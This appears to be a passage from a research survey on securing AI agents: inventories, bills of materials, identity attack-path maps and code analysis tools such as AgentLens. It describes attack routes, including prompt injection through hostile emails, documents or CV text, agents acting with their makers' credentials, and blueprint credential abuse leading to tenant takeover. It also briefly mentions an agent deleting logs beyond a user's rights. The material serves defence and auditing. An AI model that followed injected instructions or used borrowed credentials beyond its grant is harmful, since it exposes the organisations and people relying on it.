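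An agent's record should also stay in the inventory until somebody has revoked its keys, tokens and grants. Defender's inventory keeps snapshots of each agent over time and marks deleted agents instead of dropping them. This lets an investigator check which tools an agent had on the day of an incident, even if its owner has since deleted the agent.

Data stores and APIs need their own entries because several agents may share one. The entry for a data store should give its owner, the kinds of data it holds, who can write to it and which agents read it. At the invented company, outsiders can write to the customer database, which looks like an internal system, because customers type delivery notes into it. The entry for an API should list its operations, the credential each caller uses and the account the service uses to connect to other systems. A defender can then trace back from the payment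 system to every agent that can affect it.

### Automated decisions

An automated decision is an outcome, such as a refund or an account closure, that an agent settles or triggers without a person deciding the case. It needs its own inventory entry because several agents, databases and workflows may contribute to it, and because it may remain when the company replaces the agent. It also affects people who never use the agent.

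Suppose the invented company stops asking a person to approve refunds below $50. The record for that decision might read as follows.

| Field | Refunds below $50 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A customer reports that a parcel hasn't arrived |
| Inputs | The customer's report and the order value |
| Authority | The refund workflow's own connection to the payment system |
| People affected | Customers, including any with honest claims that the agent rejects |
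| Reversibility | Difficult once the money has left the company |
| Human review | None before payment; a manager looks at 20 cases a month |

A dishonest customer can now report that a parcel is missing when it has arrived. The agent follows its rules correctly and pays the customer. The customer hasn't broken into any of the company's systems or given the agent an instruction, so a filter that looks for planted instructions will find nothing. Isolating the mailbox, which closed both routes in the previous section, doesn't help either, because the customer can still make a false claim through a form with fixed choices.

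The record should therefore list who can change each input. Here the customer controls the report and much of the order value, since they choose what to order. The company could add an input that the customer can't alter, such as the courier's delivery scan. It could also cap each customer's total refunds, because otherwise someone could make many claims of $49. In an attack graph, the inputs are conditions that must all hold for the refund to be issued (an "and" node), so the defender wants at least one that an outsider can't bring about.

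The altered input can also be several systems away from the decision, like the supplier records that trigger payments in the earlier invoice example.

Sometimes an attacker wants the system to do nothing. The UK government's guidance on its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) warns that a malicious user who learns how a fraud detector works might change their behaviour to avoid a warning. Other automated decisions depend heavily on material from the person they concern. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, uses AI to compare an applicant's selfie with the photograph on an identity document the applicant has uploaded. Because anyone can upload a forgery through the proper form, the service needs further checks. GSA, the agency that runs Login.gov, lists checks for forged documents, deepfakes and images of stolen documents.

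The entry for human review can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A useful entry would give the number of cases each reviewer handles and how often they overturn the result, since a reviewer who has approved 5,000 cases in a row may not be reading them.

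### What public registers record

For 2025, 41 US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times the total for 2023, according to Brookings. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lists 32 possible fields, including the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its supplier, its stage of development and whether it involves personal information. Nine of the fields apply only to deployed uses that an agency classes as high-impact, and cover topics such as testing, monitoring, a fail-safe and a way to appeal.

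None of the 32 fields covers which tools a system can call, whose credentials it uses or what it can change. The closest is a question about whether the use has an authorization to operate, an agency's formal approval to run a system. An internal reviewer could use the answer to find more detailed security documents.

The inventory includes agents, such as FAS Vision Agentforce, a planned system that GSA classes as "Agentic AI". It is meant to answer routine questions about orders and open a case when something is wrong with a delivery. The table on GSA's website gives the system's name, purpose, topic, classification and stage, but doesn't show whether it will be able to alter an order.

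OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively unless they are high-impact. The list includes sorting incoming email, generating code, booking travel and managing security controls. These entries can be very short. For sorting incoming email, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) gives only a product name, M365 Copilot, and an estimate of 1 to 100 licences or users. That may be enough to account for routine office software, but a product that reads emails from strangers is a likely starting point for an attack path.

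Retired uses appear in one more annual inventory, after which agencies can omit them. No field asks whether anyone has revoked the system's credentials.

The inventory's test for important decisions is also too narrow for security purposes. A use counts as high-impact only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with serious effects. The 2024 rules covered uses in which AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between the two years, more than half of them on the grounds that AI wasn't the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it's much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

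A security inventory should use Friedler's wider test, because someone who can change an AI's score can influence the decision even when a person makes it. In August 2026, the US government's personnel office said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But David C used the scoring of job applicants as an example of a process that a candidate could steer with text hidden in a CV.

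Agencies also leave required fields blank. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information about managing risks. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general has since told the agency to improve how it classifies high-impact uses.

The UK's standard covers decisions more broadly. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), central government bodies must publish a record, or show how they plan to, for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect or deals directly with the public. The first part of a record gives the tool's name, a short description, a web address and a contact. The second part begins with the team, any suppliers and the senior person accountable for the tool.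 An earlier version, set out in OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard in a standard format iteration 2* (2022), has a field for the terms on which an outside supplier may access government data. A defender could use that field to trace how an attacker might reach the data through the supplier.

But the standard is about effects on the public, so it leaves out tools that matter mainly because of what they can access. The guidance gives the example of an automated scheduler that sends internal invitations from a mailbox, which probably needs no record. Its access to the mailbox could still be useful to an attacker. The guidance also advises departments to omit technical details that would create unnecessary risk, so a published record probably won't list an agent's permissions.

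It warns that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence", and recommends completing a record even when none of it is suitable for publication. Companies can likewise keep a private inventory that includes the credentials and connections a public register leaves out.

### AgentRiskBOM

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. Companies use software bills of materials to find out, for example, which of their programs contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. AI bills of materials add information about models and how developers trained them. Neither kind is designed to show whether an agent can email strangers without approval. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an additional file that covers what an agent can do and refers to the existing lists for the rest.

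The file has ten groups of fields:

- **Agent identity:** owner, purpose, version, environment and importance to the business.
- **Model:** provider, version and hosting.
- **Prompts:** fingerprints that reveal a change without revealing the text, and controls on changes.
- **Tools:** source, description, permissions, side effects and risk tier.
- **Memory and data:** sources, classification, retention and retrieval logs.
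- **Orchestration:** step limits, sandboxing, and access to code, browsers and networks.
- **Autonomy and authority:** autonomy level, highest tool tier, approval gates and emergency stop.
- **Other agents:** delegation, shared memory, trust domains and how identity passes between agents.
- **Audit:** logs of prompts, tool calls, retrievals, approvals and writes to memory.
- **Provenance:** who or what generated the file, when, its signature and references to other bills of materials.

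Whoever fills in the file can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, so a company doesn't have to disclose its prompts or raw credentials. The core fields cover most of the record suggested above, but not a retirement date or the people affected by the agent's decisions.

A program calculates a risk score from six inputs: autonomy, the highest risk tier among the tools, data sensitivity, external exposure, how long memory lasts, and weak governance. Governance counts as weaker when, for example, high-risk tools have no approval gate, logs are missing or credentials are too broad.

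Dutta and Moharir filled in files for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT, MetaGPT, OpenHands and PrivateGPT. The set covers coding agents, agents that answer from retrieved documents, and multi-agent systems. The average risk score was 53.5 out of 100. AutoGPT had the highest score, 71, because it combined high autonomy with the riskiest tier of tools and access to internal data. Seven of the 13 agents had both high autonomy and high-risk tools. A separate score rated how well the available records would support an investigation. It was low throughout, and even coding agents, the best group, averaged only 34.6 out of 100.

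To check the risk scores, Dutta and Moharir wrote a second formula with different weights. The two formulas ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave an agent the same label, such as "Moderate" or "Elevated", only 46% of the time. A security team could reasonably use the scores to decide which agents to examine first, but the labels are too inconsistent to justify approving an agent.

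The AgentRiskBOM evaluation also used 52 written risk scenarios in 14 categories, including tool poisoning, credential misuse and missing approval. The scenarios weren't attacks on the agents. A category counted as visible if a bill of materials had the fields a reviewer would need to notice that the risk applied. AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the categories relevant to the 13 agents visible, compared with 10.5% for a view based on a software bill of materials and 20.9% for one based on an AI bill of materials.

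Dutta and Moharir largely chose categories that their own schema was built to show. Inter-agent trust, for instance, counts as visible if a file has fields for delegation, shared memory, trust domains and identity propagation, which are the same fields as in the schema's group on other agents. A software bill of materials would not be expected to have them. The 100% figure therefore shows that the schema contains the fields its designers considered necessary.

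Another comparison in the paper shows the effect of this choice. It scores four formats on 16 capabilities. AgentRiskBOM gets 14 points, compared with 1 for a software bill of materials, 1.5 for an AI bill of materials and 2 for a machine-learning one. AgentRiskBOM gets full marks on 13 of the capabilities, where every other format scores zero. On the other three, which concern software dependencies, model details and training data, it scores 1 point in total, level with the software bill of materials and behind the other two.

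Still, the categories have a basis in the research on agents, where prompt injection, overbroad credentials and unclear delegation appear throughout. A list of software libraries can't show whether an agent is exposed to these problems. Dutta and Moharir have identified a real gap in the older formats, but the percentages are weak evidence of how much AgentRiskBOM would help a reviewer. A better test would give reviewers different kinds of file on incidents that somebody else had collected, and count how many of the dangerous routes they noticed.

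In a further experiment, Dutta and Moharir made 33 random changes to the files, up to three per agent, such as adding a tool, removing an approval gate or switching off logging. A program that compared the old and new versions found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each. This is useful for catching a risky change before deployment, but the program compares only the files, so it misses a new tool that a developer gives a live agent without updating its file.

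Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their approach depends on accurate declarations. A company could check some of them by generating a second file from the agent's live settings and comparing it with the declared one. For the support agent, this would reveal an undeclared tool but might miss the payment connection, which belongs to the refund workflow.

### Bills of materials for skills

Many agents also load skills, which are third-party packages of instructions or code that add an ability such as searching the web. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a bill of materials for skills in CycloneDX, a standard format for such lists. The bill of materials covers each skill's identity, declared capabilities, dependencies, trust data and known vulnerabilities.

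In early 2026, skills from OpenClaw's marketplace ran with all the agent's privileges on the machine, and publishers didn't have to declare what a skill could do. Installing one could therefore give a stranger's code access to everything the agent could reach, without changing the agent's permissions. Bhardwaj's software also analyses whether a skill can use more than its declared capabilities, so the list doesn't have to rely only on what the publisher declares. Chu proposes a similar list for whole agents that includes each MCP server's permissions.

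## Maps of the identities and credentials that agents use

An inventory can show that an agent runs under an employee's account, but someone still has to find out what that account can reach. BloodHound maps this for organisations that use Microsoft's identity systems by combining accounts, permissions and stored logins in one attack graph. SpecterOps, which develops BloodHound, gives away one edition and sells another. Its descriptions of the product explain how the mapping works, but they are also marketing, so they are weak evidence of how well it works.

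### How BloodHound came to cover agents

BloodHound's early development focused on Active Directory, which manages the accounts, groups and computers on a company's Windows network, and Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service. According to Risky Business' *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise*, penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, have used the free edition for years to find attack paths. The paid edition continuously recalculates these paths for defenders and recommends fixes.

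Each edge in BloodHound points in the direction an attacker gains power. A user who belongs to a group has an edge to that group, because membership gives the user the group's rights. A computer has an edge to anyone logged in to it, because an attacker who controls the computer may be able to steal that person's credentials. An attacker who takes over an ordinary computer while a network administrator is logged in can therefore follow two edges to the administrators' group without exploiting a software flaw.

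BloodHound 8.0 added OpenGraph, which lets users bring in data from other systems. Help Net Security's *BloodHound 8.0 debuts with major upgrades in attack path management* gives GitHub, Snowflake and Microsoft SQL Server as examples. On 28 July 2026, *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) announced extensions for Amazon's cloud and for Microsoft's agents. The agent extension was then in preview, and SpecterOps's release notes up to 19 November don't list a general release.

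*Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an extension that maps Copilot Studio, where staff can build agents with little or no code; Power Automate, which runs workflows called flows; Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own accounts; and parts of Azure AI Foundry, a platform for developers.

### An agent that uses its maker's credentials

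Suppose a support employee builds an agent in Copilot Studio and connects it to SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, with their own login. When a colleague asks the agent a question, it signs in to SharePoint as the person who built it, whom Microsoft calls the maker. SharePoint checks the maker's permissions instead of the colleague's, so the colleague may be able to read documents that only the maker is supposed to see.

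To find this path, BloodHound has to join four kinds of record: who can invoke the agent, which credentials its tools use, which account belongs to the maker, and what that account can do in other systems. Together they produce an "acts as" edge from the agent to the maker. The full path runs from the colleague to the agent, then to the maker, and then to whatever the maker can reach. Shamir points out that each step can look reasonable on its own. The colleague is allowed to use the agent, the maker set up the connection on purpose, and the maker needs the access for their job.

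Someone who can edit an agent may have more power than someone who can only chat with it. A co-author could change the agent's instructions or tools while the agent keeps using its maker's login.

The alternative is on-behalf-of access, in which the agent uses the permissions of the person who invoked it. In Copilot Studio, the agent asks that person to sign in to the connected service, and the service blocks anything their account doesn't allow. Agents with accounts in Entra Agent ID get on-behalf-of access by exchanging tokens. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* describes a user signing in through a separate application, which receives a token meant for the agent. The application passes the token to the agent's server, which exchanges it for one that works on the target service.

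On-behalf-of access would have stopped the patching agent in the Australian example from deleting logs for someone with no right to delete them, but it doesn't stop prompt injection. If a finance director asks an agent to summarise a hostile document, the agent reads it with the director's permissions, and the attacker may be able to use those permissions.

Administrators can remove the "acts as" edge one tool at a time or for a whole group of agents. Maester's *AI agents should not use author (maker) authentication for connections* describes an automated check that finds tools using the maker's login, and recommends switching each one to user authentication. Microsoft's "Control maker credential options" setting applies to every agent in an environment, which is a group of agents and flows that share rules. If an administrator allows only end-user credentials, the change takes effect immediately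 for all existing agents in the environment. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because nobody is present to sign in.

According to a Microsoft notice that itelio reposted, the setting is off unless an administrator turns it on, and the general release date is 25 August 2026. For a scheduled agent, a company would need another fix, such as a login that can open only the files the agent needs.

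It's harder to establish which credentials a new tool uses by default. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) states that tools default to the end user's credentials, but also that certain tools default to the maker's. A researcher at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security software, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio defaults to the maker's credentials. The default may depend on the tool or have changed over time, so a defender should check the setting on each tool. Microsoft supplies a search, run in its Defender product, that finds published agents using their makers' credentials.

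After spending months reverse engineering Copilot Studio agents, BeyondTrust called the use of maker credentials an "anti-pattern" in *Inside Copilot Studio*. The company has a commercial reason to highlight the problem, but Microsoft's own documentation describes the same mechanism.

### A public agent that reaches private systems

A maker can also let people use an agent without signing in. If the agent's tools use the maker's credentials, anyone with the link may be able to reach private systems through the agent. SpecterOps calls this an anonymous-to-authenticated bridge.

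In an example from Microsoft, a support employee connects a help desk agent to a company database through an MCP tool and turns off authentication because the agent is "only" for internal use. Microsoft lists ten common mistakes in setting up agents, and this setup includes more than half of them.

Finding the bridge requires the records used for the previous path plus the agent's own sign-in setting. That setting creates an edge from anonymous users to the agent, and the tools' credentials create the "acts as" edge to the maker. Different teams may review the two settings, and both can be intentional. A public agent that answers questions from a public website is harmless, and so is an internal agent that reads a database with a suitably limited account.

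Connections between agents can make the sign-in record misleading. Copilot Studio's Connected Agents feature lets agents reuse each other's capabilities. *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) reported that researchers at Zenity Labs advised companies to assume that anyone on the internet can anonymously reach any agent with the feature enabled. A defender should therefore check which agents can call a private agent, as well as whether it requires a login.

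Microsoft's *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"* explains how to block anonymous access to agents. An administrator can choose one of four policies for an environment, three of which block agents that need no sign-in. Two of those three still let a visitor open a chat and see a message written by the agent's maker before signing in. The strictest, "Require Microsoft authentication", prevents this. The control was in preview in June 2026.

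The policy also applies to agents already running, and any that break it stop responding until their makers fix them. Microsoft recommends checking first with its Copilot Studio Kit, whose inventory has a field for each agent's authentication type. A blank field means the agent requires no authentication, so a defender shouldn't treat it as missing data.

When an agent has to be public, the company can keep the anonymous edge and either remove the "acts as" edge or connect the agent through an account that can read only public material.

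### A workflow that calls another workflow

Power Automate stores logins as connections, and each flow can have its own. An agent might call a flow that looks up an order and then calls a second flow, known as a child flow, to issue a refund. The child flow uses its own connection to the payment system, so the refund may be allowed regardless of the permissions of the person who started the conversation.

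To trace this path, a defender has to link the agent's tool list, the definitions of the parent and child flows, the child's connection and the account behind that connection. Shamir lists edges from agents to flows, from one flow to another and from flows to connections. The extension doesn't yet link a connection to the identity whose access it carries, so a defender may have to look up the child flow's account separately to find out what that account can reach.

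Microsoft's control on maker credentials covers flows as well as ordinary tools. When an administrator permits only end-user credentials and an agent uses a flow as a tool, each user has to sign in to every connection the flow requires. Microsoft doesn't mention child flows, so the setting may not remove this path. A company could test this by having an employee with few permissions trigger the child flow through the agent. If the action succeeds under the stored login, the company can remove the call to the child flow or limit what the child flow's account can do.

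The hypothetical support agent's refund workflow had the same problem. Shamir describes the route in general terms and gives no test results, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the other three structures. However, the route follows directly from letting each flow use its own login.

### A blueprint that controls many agents

Entra Agent ID gives agents their own accounts, called agent identities, so they don't have to use an employee's. An organisation creates these identities from a template called a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that one blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant (an organisation's own area of Entra ID). An ordinary application has one identity per tenant.

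The blueprint holds the credential for its agent identities, which have no passwords or keys of their own. It uses the credential to get a token for a particular agent identity, then exchanges that token for another that lets it act as the agent in a service such as Microsoft's email or file storage. Anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can therefore act as any agent under it.

A defender can link the accounts through identifiers in their records. Rencore, which sells governance software for Microsoft's cloud, documents a field in each agent identity that names its blueprint. The blueprint also has a local account in each tenant, called the blueprint principal, with the same application ID. The defender then adds to the map each agent's permissions and the people who can control the blueprint. BloodHound draws edges from the blueprint to its agent identities and connects those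 identities to the accounts already in its graph, so the path can continue into Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Checking only an agent's account can miss permissions that the agent inherits. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found that inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity. They take effect only if the blueprint allows agents to inherit them and someone has granted them to the blueprint principal. In an attack graph, these would be two conditions of one "and" node.

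The outside researchers differ on which permissions agents can inherit. Datadog describes agents inheriting delegated permissions, which an application uses on behalf of a signed-in user. But in one of Compass's tests, a new agent inherited a permission that it could use without a signed-in user and that let it add credentials to other applications. Defenders should check for both kinds of permission.

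Compass also tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that Compass considered a threat to the whole tenant. One blocked permission would have let the agent read and change every application, but Entra allowed a similar permission that let the agent add credentials to those applications. Defenders therefore can't rely on the blocked list to keep agents from gaining powerful access.

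In about 460 further tests, Compass checked which roles and permissions could change blueprints, their local accounts and agent identities. Only 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners and two administrator roles could perform every action that Compass tested on the blueprint itself. An agent's sponsor could only add more sponsors, so an inventory that records a sponsor as the owner could lead a defender to the wrong person.

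Compass then tested a complete path, starting from the account of a blueprint owner. The researchers added a credential to the blueprint, signed in as one of its agents, and used that agent's role-assignment permission to give the original account the Global Administrator role, which controls the whole tenant. The test confirms that the path works in a real Entra tenant if an agent holds such a permission, but it doesn't show how many organisations have such an agent.

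No setting removes the edge between a blueprint and its working agents, because the agents need the blueprint to sign in. The defender has to cut the path before or after that edge. Datadog Security Labs recommends restricting the roles and permissions that can add blueprint credentials, and removing risky permissions from the agents. It also recommends replacing secrets, which are strings that people can easily leave in code, with certificates or federated credentials. Splitting agents among several blueprints would limit how many accounts an attacker gained at once, but the defender would have more blueprints to manage.

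These measures don't protect a customer that uses another company's blueprint, because the credential stays with the publisher. In another post, Datadog Security Labs showed how someone who controls such a blueprint could act as its agents in other organisations' tenants. The customer can't see or remove the credential, although it can check its sign-in logs to see whether a blueprint has used a secret. Datadog suggests creating a local version of the blueprint where possible. Otherwise, the customer should give the agents only permissions it would give the publisher.

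Compass warns that its research took about two weeks and that the product is changing quickly. For example, Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how people with the Agent ID Administrator role could take over accounts belonging to ordinary applications, but Microsoft has since fixed this. A map built on the old rules would show a path that no longer exists.

Datadog and Silverfort sell security products, and Compass offers a free tool for finding these problems. Their commercial interests are a reason to be cautious about how urgent the problem is. But Datadog and Compass separately found that the blueprint holds the credentials for all its agents, and Compass published enough detail for other researchers to repeat its tests.

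### False paths and missing paths

BloodHound creates an "acts as" edge only after confirming that an agent doesn't use on-behalf-of access. Otherwise, the graph could show false paths between users. Suppose a clerk and a finance director both use an agent that acts on behalf of whoever invokes it. If the graph had edges in both directions between each person and the agent, it would show a path from the clerk to the director, even though the clerk can't use the director's permissions through the agent.

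Leaving the edge out can still hide a real path. If the clerk can edit the agent, they might change its instructions and wait for the director to use it. That path depends on the clerk's right to edit the agent and on the director using it afterward, and a simple "acts as" edge can't represent those conditions.

A hypothetical example shows the rule's drawback. A company has 100 agents. It knows that 40 use their makers' credentials and 40 use on-behalf-of access, but it can't tell what the other 20 use. In fact, 8 of those 20 use their makers' credentials.

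| Rule for the 20 unknown agents | "Acts as" edges drawn | False edges | Missing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out until confirmed | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Assume they use their makers' credentials | 60 | 12 | 0 |

False edges waste investigators' time and could lead to a repair that breaks a working agent, while missing edges leave real paths open. Confirmed edges are better for deciding which settings to change, but a search for unknown routes should include uncertain edges too. The company could keep the 20 agents on a separate list and check those with the most powerful makers first.

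Shamir argues that an attack graph is useful only if its edges accurately show how control can spread, and lists several relationships that the extension didn't yet create. The table also gives examples of what a defender could miss without these relationships.

| Relationship not yet covered | What a defender could miss |
|---|---|
| Sharing of connections | A colleague who can use someone else's stored login |
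| Access from a connection to an identity | The account behind a flow and everything it can reach |
| Run-only access to flows | People who can start a flow but can't edit it |
| Foundry agents, their identities and links between agents | Paths that pass through one or more Foundry agents |
| Connections and roles within a Foundry project | People with rights over one project and the services it can open |
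| Several other relationships involving Foundry's data | Access to content or operations inside Foundry |

A map with these omissions can't show that an agent is safe, just as MulVAL's incomplete scans couldn't show that a machine was safe. SpecterOps' description of the agent extension gives no figure for how many real paths the extension misses.

Even confirmed edges can produce false paths. Suppose an agent's only tool is a SharePoint connection that uses its maker's login, and the maker also manages servers in Azure. A path from the agent through the maker to the servers is false because the agent can't use all the maker's permissions. Its SharePoint connection doesn't let it manage servers. Before changing anything, a defender should check whether the agent has a tool that can carry out the next step in the path.

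Old data can cause false paths too. According to SpecterOps's documentation, BloodHound Enterprise by default keeps most objects and relationships for seven days after it stops detecting them. This delay prevents one failed collection from erasing a real edge, but an edge that a defender has removed may stay on the map for a week. A defender who needs to confirm an urgent repair should check the live setting instead of the map.

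### Tenable's cloud attack paths

Tenable, another security software vendor, starts from cloud resources rather than the people who build and use agents. Tenable's *Map AI-Driven Attack Paths in AWS and Azure* tells users to first find AI services, including agents built on Amazon Bedrock, machine-learning workspaces in Azure and the storage that holds training data. They then run ready-made searches for paths between these resources. One search looks for routes from the internet to AI services, and another looks for cloud machines whose roles an attacker could use to reach sensitive storage.

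Some of the relationships Tenable looks for are similar to BloodHound's. It looks for accounts that can invoke a Bedrock agent without authorisation, and for accounts that can gain more power by passing a role to an AI service. But its guide doesn't cover Copilot Studio agents that use their makers' credentials. According to Kohler, Bedrock wasn't among the ten services that BloodHound's new Amazon extension covered at launch. Tenable and BloodHound could therefore each leave important gaps for a company that uses both Copilot Studio and Bedrock.

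Tenable also searches for accounts that can write to storage used for training. Someone with that access might alter how a model behaves without invoking it. BeyondTrust's *Identity Security Insights 26.05* describes a similar map for documents that an agent consults. It links the agent to its knowledge base and the storage behind it, and can show who else is able to change those documents.

BloodHound's published list of agent relationships includes people who can invoke an agent, but not everyone who can write something it reads. A map built from that list could show the path from the invented support agent to the employee's account and the finance folder. It would leave out the outsider who sends the hostile email, because the outsider never invokes the agent directly. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Overview* explains that users can add their own nodes and edges, so the company could add an edge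 to the agent from anyone who can email the support address.

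## Code analysis and controlled attacks on agents

An identity map can show that an agent's account has permission to delete files, but not whether an outsider's email can influence which file the agent deletes. That depends on the agent's code and on how its model responds to the email. Researchers trace inputs through the code, and attack agents in test environments to see how the model responds. Some also measure how much a restriction on the agent reduces both successful attacks and useful work.

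### Tracing an input through code

Static analysis means reading a program's code without running it. An analyst starts from a sensitive operation, such as running a command on the computer, and works backwards to find where its inputs come from. If the model supplies one of those inputs when it calls a tool, anyone who influences the model may also influence the operation. The analyst also looks for guards, such as a list of permitted commands or a check that a file is in the agent's own folder.

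*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, a program that automates this for agents. Cui gives the example of three tools that each run a command. The first runs whatever the model supplies. The second replaces the model's value with a fixed command. The third accepts the model's value only if it appears on a list. A simple search for code that runs commands would flag all three. AgentSecGraph draws a small graph of each operation, showing its input, any guard and the kind of effect it has, so that a reviewer can tell the three apart.

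Cui ran the program on 67 public code repositories, including coding agents, MCP servers and multi-agent systems. In 51 minutes on a laptop, it found 23,866 operations that might be sensitive. It traced an input to 9,821 of them (41.15%) and found a possible guard for 3,075 (12.88%). At least 6,746 operations (9,821 minus 3,075) therefore had a traced input and no visible guard.

The repositories may contain fewer than 6,746 security holes, because AgentSecGraph mostly follows values within one part of a program and can miss a check that happens elsewhere. It also recognised an agent framework's own code, such as the standard way of declaring a tool, around only 749 operations. At least 9,072 of the traced inputs therefore lacked this sign that a model controls them, and some may be ordinary values that no agent fills in.

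AgentSecGraph traced an input to 84% of the operations that write files, but to only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of operations that control a browser. The low figures reflect the limits of the tracing, so they aren't evidence that those operations are safe. This gap in tracing matters because a call to an external tool is often where an attack path leaves the agent's program and enters another system. Guards were also hardest to find for external tool calls. Only 1.4% of them had a possible guard, compared with 51% of file deletions.

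AgentSecGraph recovered no information about the privileges this code runs with, so a defender would have to combine its results with an identity map to see the whole attack path.

### From suspicious code to a confirmed flaw

Cui also collected 22 behaviours, from 13 repositories, that could be reproduced in controlled tests. Some tests replaced the dangerous effect with a harmless stand-in. One behaviour was a confirmed vulnerability, and another was awaiting disclosure to the developers. The other 20 were real behaviours, but Cui didn't class them as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested because of protections or limits on their use.

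Five language models helped decide which operations people should inspect first, so the 22 weren't a random sample, and the result of one in 22 is weak evidence about the rest of the 23,866.

A missing guard isn't always a vulnerability either. In a separate exercise on nine cases from two projects, four had no guard, including a tool that runs shell commands on a Windows computer. Cui doesn't claim that any of the nine is a vulnerability. The tool is meant to run commands, so its code may contain no mistake. But if a company connected it to an agent that reads strangers' emails, the strangers could reach the computer.

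AgentSecGraph used the same nine cases to measure how much information a reviewer would lose with less detailed versions of its graphs. The full graphs kept 91.1% of the relevant facts, compared with 40% for a simplified graph and 20% for a list of operations. The reduced versions scored lower by design, because the simplified graph keeps only two of the five kinds of fact and the list keeps only one. The comparison confirms that the full graphs hold more information, but it does not show that reviewers make better decisions with it.

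Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, combined code analysis with attacks on the running agent. Their tool, AgentLens, works in four stages:

1. **Build a graph.** AgentLens reads the agent's code and settings. Its nodes are components such as functions, tools and memory, and its edges show how they call each other and pass data. AgentLens marks components with possible weaknesses, which it takes from public vulnerability databases and from a scan by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It also records the agent's guards.
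2. **Derive paths.** It follows the edges from each place where untrusted content can enter to each sensitive operation. It drops any path contained in a longer one, and keeps one path from each group with the same start, end and weaknesses.
3. **Run the agent.** For each path, a language model writes a test attack that takes the guards into account. It places the attack inside a realistic task of up to five turns, because some operations become available only partway through a job.
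4. **Check for a violation.** AgentLens compares what happened with conditions that the researchers set in advance, such as the agent reading a file outside its workspace. Security experts then review the findings.

ATAG relied on people to describe the application and its possible attacks, whereas AgentLens takes much of that information from the code and then tries each path. Lv and colleagues used AgentLens on five popular open-source coding agents.

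| Agent | Components marked as weak | Paths tested | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The audits found an average of 14 paths per agent, and 62.86% of them were confirmed. Each audit took about 40 minutes. Goose had almost ten times as many weak components as Roo-Code but only one more path, so the number of weak components is a poor guide to the number of paths open to an attacker. Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

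One of these entries concerns Aider, a coding assistant. A project's README file, which explains how to use the project, lists an internal cloud address as a source of documentation. That address can expose information about the machine Aider runs on. Aider asks the user to confirm before fetching the page but doesn't check whether the address is internal. The user approves the request because it fits the task, and approval offers little protection when the user can't tell from the request what is wrong with it.

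In the test, the user also asked Aider to fetch the address, so this route is less alarming than one that needs only a hostile README. At least two of the other published flaws also start from something the user supplies. A user who tricks an agent on their own laptop may gain nothing they couldn't already get, but on a shared agent with wider permissions, the same flaw could give one user access to another's files.

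### AgentLens, AgentFuzz and Agent Audit

Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with two earlier tools. AgentFuzz works out which chains of function calls lead to sensitive operations, then has a language model write and revise prompts to trigger them. Agent Audit analyses an agent's code and settings without running it.

AgentLens found 11 confirmed vulnerabilities in Langflow, an application for building agents, while AgentFuzz found three and Agent Audit found none. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, so it can miss those that need several steps. Some of Agent Audit's warnings were about dummy keys in test files, which are harmless when the application runs.

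The two earlier tools ranked in the opposite order on Aider, where AgentLens found eight vulnerabilities, Agent Audit three and AgentFuzz none. AgentFuzz identified 171 call chains and produced 30 starting prompts from the relevant ones, but none of the prompts reached its target. Two applications are too few to show which of the earlier tools is generally better. AgentLens's developers also ran the comparison themselves and counted only flaws that at least one of the three tools had reported, so the number that all three missed is unknown.

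OpenClaw provided a better test, because other people had already found its flaws. Lv and colleagues chose 20 published vulnerabilities that they could reproduce in one version of the assistant. AgentLens found 15 of the 20 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens uses, was also run three times on its own. It found two vulnerabilities in each of two runs and none in the other. The model may have seen reports of these flaws in training, but that would have helped it in those runs too. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the graph and the staged testing.

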